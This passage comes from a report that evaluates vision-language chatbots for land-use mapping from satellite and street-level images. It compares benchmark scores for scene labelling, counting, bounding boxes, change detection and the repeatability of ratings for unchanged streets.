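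| Model | EuroSAT, visible light | EuroSAT, extra bands added |
|---|---|---|
| LEO (the researchers' own) | 75.2% | 81.3% |
| DOFA-CLIP | 78.8% | 58.5% |
| Llama3-MS-CLIP | 60.4% | 57.4% |

The two older models accept the extra bands but performed worse with them, and DOFA-CLIP dropped by 20 points. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this is because DOFA-CLIP's captioned training data included few multispectral images. They trained LEO to match its representation of a multispectral image to a strong general vision model's representation of the visible bands, so that a text encoder built for ordinary photographs works with both. Across seven datasets, LEO gained 5.2 points from the extra bands. The largest gain was on flood mapping, where muddy water can look like land in a photograph.

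LEO's 81.3% is not strictly comparable with Gemini's 72.7%, because Wolf and colleagues chose the input size using validation data and averaged over 105 phrasings of each class name. Such choices can matter a lot. Kim and colleagues, for example, list Llama3-MS-CLIP at 67.8% on EuroSAT with extra bands, ten points above the score in the table. Smaller gaps between papers are weak evidence of which model is better. For BigEarthNet, Wolf and colleagues report mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the tiles for each class and is not comparable with an F1 score.

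Classifiers trained on EuroSAT's own labels are much more accurate than all of these. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* reports accuracies above 90% for them. As with the sharper aerial images, the classifiers have learned from training what the labels mean in practice.

A later general chatbot has not closed the gap on BigEarthNet's images. Herzog and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 visible-light pictures from a newer version of the dataset and asked which classes were present. It answered 61.6% of yes/no questions and 38.1% of four-option questions correctly. After the same correction for guessing used for the landmarks, these scores are 0.23 and 0.17. The questions were deliberately hard, with wrong answers close in meaning to the right ones. The percentages cannot be compared with the F1 scores above.

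The same researchers fine-tuned InternVL3-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on the dataset's training images. Across all question types, including area and position, it scored 73.3% on yes/no questions and 65.8% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 60.4% and 34.9% for GPT-5.2. InternVL3-1B also received radar and the extra Sentinel-2 bands, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the bands and how much from the training. The bands alone did not help EarthDial, a remote-sensing chatbot that accepts them. With them, its accuracy on yes/no questions about which classes were present fell from 64.5% to 37.5%. Fine-tuning the small model for every task took about two days on four graphics processors, a modest amount of computing for anyone who has to label a whole region and already has a land-cover map to train on.

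## Reading land use and street conditions from ground-level photographs

A photograph taken from the road may show signs, shop windows, entrances and the people who use a building, which an overhead image usually misses. *Unsupervised Urban Land Use Mapping with Street View Contrastive Clustering* (2025) recommends street photographs for land-use mapping because they capture more of the human activity that distinguishes one use from another.

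### What the camera misses

Most street-level cameras travel by car, so they record what faces the road and would usually miss a workshop in the yard behind a house. Fan, Feng and Biljecki (2025), in *Coverage and bias of street view imagery in mapping the urban environment*, estimated how much of central London Google Street View shows, allowing for trees, vehicles and other buildings in the way. Street View covered 62.4% of the buildings, but on average only 12.4% of a building's facade. Non-residential buildings were over-represented, so a map made from these photographs would tend to show too little housing, whereas GPT-4V's errors on overhead images tended to show too much.

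Volunteers' photographs leave larger gaps in coverage. In *OpenFACADES*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) matched pictures from the volunteer site Mapillary to 1.6 million buildings in seven cities. They obtained a usable image for 31% of the buildings overall, from 14% in Helsinki to 62% in Amsterdam.

Ground-level photographs often leave out the upper floors of tall buildings. In *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?*, Tan (2026) asked three small chatbots (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash) how many floors a building had. For buildings of one to four floors, their answers were within one floor of the mapped number 86% to 92% of the time. For buildings of 15 floors or more, they were that close 3% to 22% of the time. Most of the high-rise photographs that Tan inspected cut off the roofline or looked up at a steep angle. Such a photograph may show a ground-floor shop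 but none of the flats above it.

### Matching photographs to descriptions

Before chatbots, researchers labelled street photographs by matching them to phrases, one for each class, with CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. A phrase such as "commercial area" is rather abstract, so UrbanCLIP translated urban functions into 354 types of object that a photograph can show. In Shenzhen, it reached a weighted F1 of 0.655, with 0.82 for residential areas and 0.72 for commercial ones, according to *Towards General Urban Monitoring with Vision-Language Models*, a review of 32 studies by Torneiro, Monteiro and colleagues (2025).

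In New York, CLIP agreed with the reference on mixed land use about 65% of the time, and 66.4% when its text prompts included location information. Another system combined the facade's appearance with the text on signs and scored 0.84 on 539 photographs from four Indian cities. The cities, classes and measures differ too much to rank these methods, but the second system shows why researchers turned to models that can read text in images.

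### Chatbots labelling building use

A chatbot can read a sign and interpret the rest of the scene in one step. In an early demonstration, *Examining the Commitments and Difficulties Inherent in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini correctly sorted every building in the test into one of six types. Larger tests have since produced much lower scores.

Few such tests exist. Besides Liang and colleagues' study and Tan's, there is *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning* (Shabrina, Asa and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a coastal district of Jakarta. None of the three studies combined street photographs with overhead images to label building use, and none tested a leading model of late 2026.

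| Test | Sample | Classes | Reference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | about 5,000 images, seven cities | 10 building types | OpenStreetMap and government data | GPT-4o: 58% correct |
| Shabrina and colleagues | 6,000 images, North Jakarta | 12 current uses | engineers and architects | F1 of 0.62 to 0.65 |
| Tan, building type | 97 buildings, seven metropolitan areas | 6 types | OpenStreetMap | 72% to 77% correct |
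| Tan, building function | 200 buildings, New York | 21 functions | BuildingSense dataset | 59% to 63% correct |

Tan's two results differ more than they appear to. Always giving the most common answer would score 59% on building type. But the chatbots also did well on the rarer types, with an average recall per class of 63% to 76%. They clearly used the photographs, because their accuracy fell by 59 to 67 percentage points when Tan substituted a picture of a different type of building.

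The labels of nearby buildings alone gave the correct building function 56% of the time, nearly as often as the chatbots did. Most of the New York buildings are residential, and the chatbots' F1 averaged only about 0.25 when all 21 functions were weighted equally. They therefore recognised housing much better than most other uses, as GPT-4V did in overhead images.

The reference labels also mean different things. The Jakarta experts worked from photographs, so the score measures how often a chatbot classifies a photograph as an expert would. If a house has a business inside but no sign outside, the expert and the chatbot may both call it residential, and the answer will count as correct. Mixed-use and residential buildings were often confused, and Shabrina and colleagues note that experts also find them hard to tell apart without a visit. Map labels can record uses that no photograph shows,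 but they contain errors and follow local conventions.

The Jakarta photographs were a favourable sample because the researchers kept only 29,937 of 63,729 images, dropping buildings that were set back from the road or largely hidden behind trees or vehicles. The step-by-step prompt told the models to infer the answer from similar buildings nearby when the main building was unclear. This is sensible, but it makes the models more likely to classify an unusual building among houses as housing.

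### How much training adds

Specialist training helped less here than with overhead images. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three small versions of the general-purpose model InternVL2.5 on labelled street photographs. The models' accuracy rose from 44–48% to 60–62%, only slightly above the 58% that GPT-4o scored without fine-tuning. Conventional image classifiers trained for the task scored 47–54%, below GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had generated some of their training labels.

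If thousands of local examples add so little to GPT-4o's performance, many of the remaining mistakes probably come from missing evidence in the photographs and errors in the labels. GPT-4o's first or second choice was right 75% of the time, so many of its errors were confusions between two plausible types. A user can ask for its top two choices and check only the buildings where the difference matters.

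Training on street photographs also carried over fairly well to a new city. In Brussels, which was not in the training data, one of the fine-tuned models labelled 58% of building types correctly, compared with 37% and 26% for two conventional classifiers. A general model is therefore a reasonable starting point for a city with no labels of its own.

### Adding records to the photograph

Text can supply information that photographs lack. Tan gave the chatbots descriptions of the New York buildings without the photographs. Naming nearby points of interest in the descriptions raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.1 percentage points, but changing the address made little difference. Photographs helped most when the description named no point of interest.

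However, chatbots tend to rely on the text they receive. When Tan added a false record, their answers usually moved towards it. When estimating the number of floors, Gemini and Qwen followed the record most often for tall buildings, where the photographs showed the least. If a planner shows a chatbot the official register and asks whether it matches the photograph, the chatbot may just repeat the register. It is safer to get an answer from the photograph alone, then compare it with the register.

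### Street conditions and matters of opinion

Chatbots can miss physical street conditions, such as cracks in a road, even when they are visible. On 300 road photographs from Beijing, the three chatbots Tan tested detected only 5% to 24% of the labelled damage. On Seattle street corners, half of which had a kerb ramp, they correctly judged whether a ramp was present 53% to 76% of the time, while the city's own register was right 78% of the time.

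Other questions require judging whether a street looks safe, well kept or wealthy. The chatbots' answers are usually compared with those of people who saw the same picture. House prices offer a partial outside check on wealth, and the chatbots Tan tested did poorly on it. From ten street photographs of an area, their estimates were off by 2.1 to 3.0 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 9.9. Tan also describes a study in which telling models the location lowered their ratings of wealth and beauty for African cities and raised them for Asian and North American ones, even with the same images.

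Such ratings are already easy to produce in bulk. Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, used the open model Gemma 3 27B to rate the condition of buildings across the United States. They then trained smaller models to reproduce its ratings, some of which were 30 times as fast as Gemma. The smaller models can inherit the large model's standard of good condition, so agreement between them is not evidence that residents would agree with the ratings.

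### Seven models and twelve people in Montreal

In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, Mushkani (2025) compared chatbots with people on 100 Montreal street scenes, half of them photographs and half realistic synthetic images. Twelve participants from seven community organisations described the scenes along thirty dimensions, from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Seven models answered the same questions, giving all thirty answers for a scene in a single line.

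For questions with one answer, the score is the share of scenes where the model matched the majority. For questions with several answers, it is the number of options that both the model and the people chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the people chose trees and grass and the model chose trees, grass and bushes, the score is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

| Model | Questions with several answers | All dimensions |
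|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| o4-mini | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The two columns cannot both be plain averages over the dimensions. About two-thirds of the dimensions allow several answers, so if Claude Sonnet averaged 0.48 on those, its overall average would be at least 0.32 even if it scored zero on the rest. Missing answers were probably counted differently in the two columns, and the exact values deserve little weight.

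The models agreed most with the participants on spatial layout, the number of people present, vegetation, the type of buildings and the size of the space, with average scores of 0.39 to 0.47. Most models did better on visible features than on judgements. The models scored near zero on sustainability, public amenities and cultural elements, partly because the scenes contained few examples. The scoring gave no credit when a model and the participants agreed that a question did not apply, so models could lose points on rare features but had little chance to gain any.

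### Where people disagree

The participants agreed most about seating, economic activity and the number of people present, and much less about design, size and time. The models generally scored higher where the participants agreed more. However, their scores for economic activity were only middling despite high human agreement, which suggests that the models missed visible evidence. Size was among their best dimensions despite low human agreement, perhaps because the scoring left out scenes where the participants' votes were tied.

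The answer options caused some of the disagreement. Participants could choose only one answer for maintenance, but the list included both "clean" and "well maintained", and a street can easily be both. The descriptions offered for overall impression were inviting, accessible, comfortable, inclusive, safe and secure, or diverse, so someone who found the street threatening could only answer "cannot judge" or "not applicable". Several models chose "not applicable" more often than people did, but the models had been instructed to use it whenever the evidence was unclear.

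The majority answer is also less reliable than it sounds, because each scene had only one to three annotators. Suppose 60% of residents would call a square comfortable and 40% would call it inviting. A model that always answers "comfortable" gives the majority view. It will still be scored correct only 60% of the time if one randomly chosen resident supplies the reference label, and 65% of the time if the label is the majority vote of three (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The remaining errors come from the choice of annotators, so improving the model cannot remove them.

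Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, concludes that disagreement and refusals to judge should count as results. Mushkani argues that testers should publish the spread of answers and the level of human agreement next to a model's score, and that the people affected should have a say in the categories. Mushkani opposes leaving matters of opinion out of the tests, even though this would make the labels more stable, because planners would still ask chatbots about comfort and safety but would have no evidence of how the answers relate to people's views.

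There is a strong case for reporting the spread of opinions. If half the residents find a street safe and half do not, a planner needs to know that, and a single label hides it. Questions about trees or benches have a correct answer, so disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake. Tan (2026) found in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* that scores for opinions can also change when someone photographs an unchanged street again.

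### Ratings of pictures and experience of places

High agreement among people rating photographs does not show that their ratings describe the place accurately. In *Do Street View Imagery and Public Participation GIS align*, Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues (2025) had 24 people, mostly university students and staff, rate the visual appeal of 1,967 Street View images of Helsinki. The ratings were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect consistency). The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from the visible amounts of vegetation, road, buildings and other features, then compared its predictions with places that residents had marked on a map as attractive or unattractive for walking.

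With a moderate threshold, the predictions agreed with residents on 67% of the attractive places and 77% of the unattractive ones. With a strict threshold, which required a score at least one standard deviation above or below the city's average, agreement fell to 27% and 29%. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of all images would pass the strict threshold in each direction, so the agreement was better than chance but weak.

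Noise, traffic and the number of people around helped explain the mismatches. The images dated from 2009 to 2017 and the survey from 2019, so some streets may also have changed in between. Many places, especially green spaces without road access, were left out because they had too few street images nearby. Yet green space was one of the main reasons residents gave for liking a place.

A chatbot given only the photograph lacks the same information as the Helsinki model, which was not a chatbot. Even if the chatbot predicted the 24 raters' scores perfectly, it could still rate a leafy street beside a loud road higher than the people who walk there do.

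## Counting, locating and comparing

A chatbot can correctly label an image as a car park and still be unable to say how many cars it shows, where a particular car is, or whether there were more a year earlier. Tarmac, painted bays and rows of vehicles all point to the same label, so the model can miss half the cars and still label the image correctly. But missing even one car can make a count wrong. If a model has an independent 95% chance of finding each of 30 houses and never invents one, it will label the street as housing almost every time but find all 30 only 21% of the time (0.95 to the power of 30).

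The image tokens make the task harder. Claude's patches are 28 pixels wide, so at a ground sample distance of 0.5 m each one covers 14 by 14 m, enough room for a dozen parked cars. A single token then has to encode the number and arrangement of the cars, along with everything else in the patch. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* reports that several widely used models had trouble with questions about small objects.

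Chatbots answer in text, which also makes counting and locating objects harder. A conventional detector draws a box around each object, and software counts the boxes. A chatbot can write "24" without first marking each car. When it locates an object, it writes the corners of the box as digits, so one wrong digit can move the box by hundreds of pixels.

### Scoring boxes and counts

Under intersection over union, the usual score for boxes, a model's box can fail even if it contains half of the object. Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and the model's box is the same size but shifted 50 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 5,000 square pixels and together cover 15,000, so the score is 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The same shift lowers the score more for small objects. A shift of 5 pixels lowers the score of a 100-pixel box to 0.90, but that of a car 9 pixels long to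 0.29.

Mean absolute error (the average size of the mistakes) and R² (how well the counts follow the true ones from image to image) can rank two counting models in opposite orders. In this invented example, two models count the houses in four images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | – |
| Model A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
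| Model B | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 0.8 |

Model A always counts half the houses, but its counts still rank the images correctly by number of houses. Model B's counts are closer to the true numbers on average, but they don't distinguish the first two images.

R² here is the squared correlation. A stricter version also penalises bias and would give Model A −0.5. Zhang and Wang appear to use the squared correlation, because they report an R² of 0 for Qwen-VL-Chat's tree counts, which were off by 8.4 million on average, and the stricter version would be far below zero.

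### GPT-4V's counts and boxes

In Zhang and Wang's detailed results, GPT-4V's counts followed the true numbers moderately well for vehicles and buildings, but poorly for trees and animals. Their summary gives a slightly lower R² for trees than the detailed results do.

| Objects | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error | R² | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 32 | – | 0.68 | – |
| Vehicles | 2.9 | 82% | 0.61 | 15% |
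| Trees | 23 | 189% | 0.25 | 21% |
| Animals | 7.0 | 94% | 0.08 | 2% |

Answering "zero" for every image would give a relative error of 100%. GPT-4V's relative error was slightly below that for animals and far above it for trees, although this measure heavily penalizes overcounts in images with few objects. GPT-4V's vehicle counts could help separate images with many vehicles from those with few, but a specialist model had a mean absolute error of only 0.25 vehicles, less than a tenth of GPT-4V's error. The vehicle, tree and animal scores exclude the images that GPT-4V refused to count.

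LLaVA-v1.5's tree counts were badly biased but still informative. They were off by 148 trees per image on average, yet their R² of 0.35 was the highest of the five models.

GPT-4V did even worse at drawing boxes around objects. In the DIOR-RSVG test, the model receives an 800-by-800-pixel image and a short description of one object, and must return the object's box. Only 7.6% of GPT-4V's boxes had an overlap above 0.5 with the true box, compared with 76.8% for a specialist model. The centres of its boxes were on average 147 pixels from the true centres. Two random points in such an image would be about 417 pixels apart on average, so GPT-4V's boxes were roughly in the right area.

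Part of the problem may be the coordinate format. LLaVA-v1.5 scored zero because all its coordinates were below 1, which Zhang and Wang interpret as a failure to understand the size of the image. The model may instead have given positions as fractions of the image's width, which software could have converted to pixels. GPT-4V's images were also shrunk from 800 to 768 pixels. If the model gave positions in the smaller image, boxes near the bottom right corner would be about 30 pixels off both horizontally and vertically.

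### Locating objects since GPT-4V

Later general models place boxes more accurately, but the gains are uneven. The table shows the share of boxes above each of two overlap thresholds, using figures compiled by Ma and colleagues. RSVG is a second test of the same kind.

| Model | Type | DIOR-RSVG, above 0.5 | DIOR-RSVG, above 0.7 | RSVG, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 17.6% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
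| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general | 20.8% | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5 | general | 26.1% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | general | 26.6% | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | general | 57.8% | 44.1% | 23.0% |
| SkySenseGPT | remote sensing | 60.8% | 26.5% | 39.5% |
| RSThinker | remote sensing | 93.1% | 90.2% | 64.0% |

GPT-5 placed more than three times as many bounding boxes correctly as GPT-4V, though the two tests may have used different samples and prompts. Qwen3-VL, a much smaller open model, did more than twice as well as GPT-5 on DIOR-RSVG. Its developers particularly emphasized locating objects, so training on boxes may matter more for this task than general ability.

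Qwen3-VL's lead over GPT-5 shrinks to fewer than five points on RSVG, and RSThinker's score also falls sharply. Ma and colleagues rate the risk that models were trained on related data as medium to high for both tests. They measured Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 themselves but took the other scores in the table from RSThinker's developers, who had an interest in the result.

GPT-4o did even worse than GPT-4V in another test, *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024). Fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's boxes had an overlap above 0.5, and only 3.9% passed the lenient threshold of 0.25. It did badly on large objects as well as small ones, so object size cannot be the whole explanation. Sphinx, a small open model trained to link words to image regions, had an overlap above 0.5 for 34% of its boxes.

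Scores for commercial models also differ between papers. *GeoSolver* (2026) reports that their average overlap is typically below 0.15, whereas Ma and colleagues list 0.25 to 0.28 on DIOR-RSVG. The choice of images or the coordinate format could explain the difference. Before relying on a chatbot's boxes, users should draw a few on the image. If they are all shifted towards the top left corner, the model is probably using a different scale, and multiplying the coordinates by a constant may fix them.

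### Counting since GPT-4V

Danish and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 71% of questions about scenes correctly but only 40% of counting questions. Each question had five options, so after correcting for guessing the scores are 0.64 and 0.25. The wrong options in the counting questions were 20% and 40% above or below the true count, so a model had to estimate the count to within about 10% to choose reliably.

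With this design, the right answer is always the middle number if all four wrong counts appear, so a model could score 100% without the image by picking that number. The best counting score was 44%, so none of the models seems to have relied on this.

The gap between identifying and counting also appears when the images come from the same collection. In Ma and colleagues' tests on LHRS-Bench, GPT-4o scored 70.5% on identifying objects and places but 50.4% on quantities. Qwen3-VL scored 75.2% and 58.4%. A model that draws accurate bounding boxes can still miscount. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, which shows ten aeroplanes near a runway, GPT-4o answered 10, InternVL3.5 answered 1, and RSThinker, the best model at drawing boxes, answered 13.

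When models must give the count themselves, their accuracy varies widely between tests. Across four sets of overhead images in *GeoSolver*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the exact count 25% to 52% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 29% to 64% of the time.

Newer models have mostly been tested on ordinary photographs, where counting accuracy depends heavily on the number of objects. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact count for 74% to 82% of photographs with two to ten objects, depending on the test condition. With 8 to 80 objects, that fell to between 21% and 25%. A residential block seen from above often has dozens of houses, which would put it in the second range.

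In *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to test perception separately from reasoning and knowledge. The team at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, looked for the first mistake in leading models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks. They used these mistakes to define ten basic visual abilities, then wrote 3,000 questions that each test one ability. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60% overall. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reproduces scores by ability from the September 2026 leaderboard.

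| Model | Counting | Locating | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 76.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 70.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 52.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52.9% | 70.4% | 56.1% |

The questions were built around known failures, so these scores understate accuracy on easy images. Claude Fable 5 was far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at locating but slightly worse at counting, so a good score on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on the other. The leaderboard did not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

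### Distances, directions and shares of land

Many planning questions are about the relation between objects, such as how many houses stand within 50 m of a river. *EarthSpatialBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 325,000 such questions about overhead images 512 m wide, with pixels of about 1 m and reference answers calculated from mapped outlines. The table shows the results for distance questions with the plain prompt. The F1 for boxes uses a very lenient threshold, with any overlap above 0.1 counted as a match.

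| Model | Yes/no questions correct | Mean error in counts | F1 for boxes | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 1.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 1.90 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL (Thinking) | 71% | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 1.47 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| InternVL3.5 | 59% | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

GPT-5 was best at identifying whether two objects were within a given distance, but poor at marking those objects. Its estimates of exact distance were off by about 94 m on average. When asked for the angle from one object to another, it was off by 119°, no better than a random answer. A step-by-step prompt reduced that error to 56°, but also lowered accuracy on the yes/no distance questions from 86% to 70%.

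The researchers also varied how the question identified the objects. All the models estimated angles much more accurately when the question gave coordinates for both objects than when it described them in words. The models could therefore do much of the geometry, and most of the error came from finding the objects. GPT-5 and Claude had particular trouble locating every building in an image, which a housing count requires.

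Estimating shares of land requires measurement, though not counting. *Built Environment Reasoning from Remote Sensing Imagery Using Large Vision–Language Models* (Wang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests seven small open models on four-option questions about quantities such as the share of land covered by buildings. The images are tiles about 450 m wide from 335 US metropolitan areas.

| Share of land | InternVL3, before fine-tuning | InternVL3, after | GeoChat, before | GeoChat, after |
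|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by buildings | 36.2% | 62.6% | 22.1% | 44.6% |
| Green | 45.7% | 72.2% | 41.3% | 63.9% |
| Sealed surfaces | 36.0% | 60.7% | 22.9% | 49.3% |

The percentages show how often the models chose the right option, and guessing would score 25%. Before fine-tuning, GeoChat did no better than guessing on buildings and sealed surfaces, although it specialises in overhead images. Fine-tuning on about 67,000 questions greatly improved both models' scores, but InternVL3 still got more than a third of the building questions wrong.

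Some of the remaining errors may come from the reference answers, which Wang and colleagues calculated from OpenStreetMap. OpenStreetMap is incomplete in some cities, and its land-use outlines may class a leafy residential block as housing, which leaves the garden trees out of the green share. A specialist model that labels every pixel is usually a more direct way to measure shares of land, because software can add up the pixels.

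### Comparing two dates

To compare two images, a model has to find the same object in both, judge its condition in each, and ignore differences in light, season and viewing angle. Zhang and Wang gave GPT-4V satellite images from before and after disasters and asked it to count the buildings with no damage, minor damage or major damage, and those that were destroyed. Its counts of buildings before the disaster had an R² of 0.68, but its damage counts had almost no relation to the true numbers.

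| Category | Mean absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 45 | 0.11 |
| Minor damage | 5 | 0.06 |
| Major damage | 4 | 0.06 |
| Destroyed | 4 | 0.11 |

The errors of four or five buildings look small, probably because most images contain few damaged buildings. A model that always answered "none" could also have a small average error, but it would be useless to a relief team. GPT-4V consistently undercounted damaged buildings, so its mistakes would make a disaster look less serious than it is.

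GPT-4o's results on other comparisons were mixed. Danish and colleagues report that it scored 57% on multiple-choice questions about the number of damaged buildings, but only 17% on questions about changes to farm ponds. The best of the four models they tested on farm ponds scored 21%, about the same as guessing among five options. But adding images from other dates helped all four models classify land use, perhaps because the use often stays the same and each image gives another chance to recognise it.

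A chatbot can also label the images from each date separately, and the user can then look for labels that differ. This works badly when change is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plots have changed use, the model labels 90% of plots correctly at each date, and its errors are independent. For 18% of the 980 unchanged plots, exactly one of the two labels will be wrong, giving about 176 false changes. The model will label both dates correctly for only about 16 of the 20 real changes. In practice, the model may repeat a mistake at both dates, which would reduce the number of false changes, but differences between the cameras could add more.

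Asking a narrower question about something visible, such as whether a plot has a new building, avoids some of these errors. The user still needs to check the reported changes and a sample of the plots where the model reported none.

### Zooming, marking and calling a detector

Much of the difficulty lies in finding the objects, so an obvious remedy is to let the model zoom in or hand that step to another program. The evidence for zooming is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' test, it lowered the hallucination rate of the specialist GeoZero by 11 percentage points. But the scores that Ma and colleagues list show no consistent gain for ZoomEarth, a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to crop and zoom. On DIOR-RSVG, 34.6% of ZoomEarth's boxes had an overlap above 0.5, compared with 36.3% for Qwen2.5-VL itself. Above 0.7, ZoomEarth did better, with 21.9% against 15.9%. Different teams measured the two models,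 and the images are only 800 pixels wide, which leaves little to gain from zooming. Zooming should help more with very large images.

Cutting an image into crops can inflate counts, because an object on a cut can appear in two crops and be counted twice. In a square scene 1 km wide, a three-by-three grid would cut through about 6% of buildings 15 m wide, and a ten-by-ten grid would cut through about 25%. The usual remedy is to overlap the crops enough to show each object whole, and to count an object only in the crop that contains its centre.

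Another approach is to mark each object before counting. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) had image generators paint a dot on each object in a photograph and then counted the dots. GPT-Image-2, which painted dots, and GPT-5.4, which wrote a number, both had a mean absolute error of 8.6 objects. However, the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 15.6 for GPT-Image-2 and 44.4 for GPT-5.4, so marking seems to have prevented some very large errors. The dots can merge in dense scenes, but they let a user see which objects the model missed.

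Marking objects on an image helps some models but not others. When Xu and colleagues highlighted the relevant objects instead of giving their coordinates, the counting errors of the two Qwen3-VL versions fell by 2.2 and 2.8 objects on one type of question, but GPT-5's bounding boxes mostly got worse.

A chatbot can also call a detector and answer from its output. Little direct evidence shows how much this improves the same chatbot's answers on overhead images, but the specialist scores suggest that the gain could be large. When counting vehicles, the specialist counter alone was off by 0.25 on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4V. The tool has to suit the scene. *RS-OVC* (2026) notes that dedicated counting models usually do better than detectors when objects are dense or blurred, while detectors tend to be slightly better in simple, sparse scenes.

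The detector should also supply a box for every object used in the calculation. Xu and colleagues found that giving coordinates for one object and describing the other in words led to larger errors than describing both in words. With boxes for both, ordinary mapping software can calculate the distance exactly, and the chatbot only has to turn the user's question into the right calculation.

### Which land-use questions need these skills

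A map of the main use of each block mostly requires scene labels, so a chatbot that cannot count may still be useful for it. Other common questions depend directly on counts, positions or comparisons:

| Question | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| How many dwellings are there per hectare? | the number of buildings, and of homes in each |
| How much of a plot is built on? | the outlines of the buildings |
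| How many parking spaces does a shopping centre have? | the number of small, closely packed objects |
| Which houses stand within 50 m of a river? | the position of every house, and distances |
| Has farmland become housing? | the use at both dates |

When a model estimates dwelling density, an undercount that varies with density is harder to correct than a constant one. If the model always finds three-quarters of the houses, a planner can still rank neighbourhoods by density and correct the counts with a checked sample. But if it finds 90% of the houses in an area with 20 per hectare and 60% in one with 60 per hectare, it will report densities of 18 and 36, and the second area will look twice as dense as the first instead of three times. No single correction factor can fix both figures, so the planner needs to check dense areas separately.

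Even a perfect count of roofs gives the number of buildings, not homes, because one roof may cover a single house or forty flats. Street photographs don't always help, since they often cut off the upper floors of tall buildings. Overhead images can also miss changes of use. New houses on a field are visible, but a shop converted into flats may keep the same roof, so a planner would need a street photograph or the planning register to detect the conversion.

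## Repeated answers, refusals and stated confidence

A chatbot's answer about the same scene can change when someone resends the request, rewords or reorders the questions, takes a new photograph, or unknowingly gets a different version of the model under the same name. Repeatability is the degree to which the answer stays the same despite these changes. If it is low, a planner who compares a street's scores from 2021 and 2023 cannot tell whether the street itself changed. High agreement with human raters does not guarantee repeatability, because such comparisons usually use only one photograph of each place.

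### Scores for streets that did not change

Tan's *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* measures all four kinds of variation. Its main images come from Google Street View, whose cars photographed the same positions in five US cities repeatedly between 2007 and 2023. Annotators for an earlier dataset had marked every substantial redevelopment. They marked none at 435 positions, which gave Tan 4,648 pairs of consecutive photographs showing an unchanged street in the same direction from almost the same spot.

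Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each photograph from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities. Six are impressions: how safe, lively, beautiful, wealthy, boring and depressing the street looks. The others are greenery, pavement condition, building condition, street furniture, enclosure and visual order. Tan set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick the most likely token at each step and should keep its answers stable. The table shows the average gap between two scores, in points. The later batch ran two months after the main one.

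| What changed between the two scores | Main batch | Later batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| File compression | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Order of the twelve questions | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Photograph of the same street | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Street | 1.19 | – |

In the main batch, the first three rows are based on only 40 photographs from a worldwide collection. The later batch used 400 of the Street View images and gave similar results, except that repeating an identical request no longer produced nearly the same score.

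Saving an image at JPEG quality 88 instead of 92 made no difference that anyone could see, but it moved the image's scores by more than 40% of the gap between two different streets. A new photograph of the same street moved them by two-thirds of that gap. Liveliness scores differed more between two photographs of one street than between two streets.

The two-thirds figure is somewhat harsh because it compares differences between single photographs of one street with differences between street averages, each taken over all of a street's photographs. Single photographs of different streets differ by 1.57 points on average, and photographs of the same street differ by about half as much. Tan uses the averages because the differences between them are closer to what a map should show.

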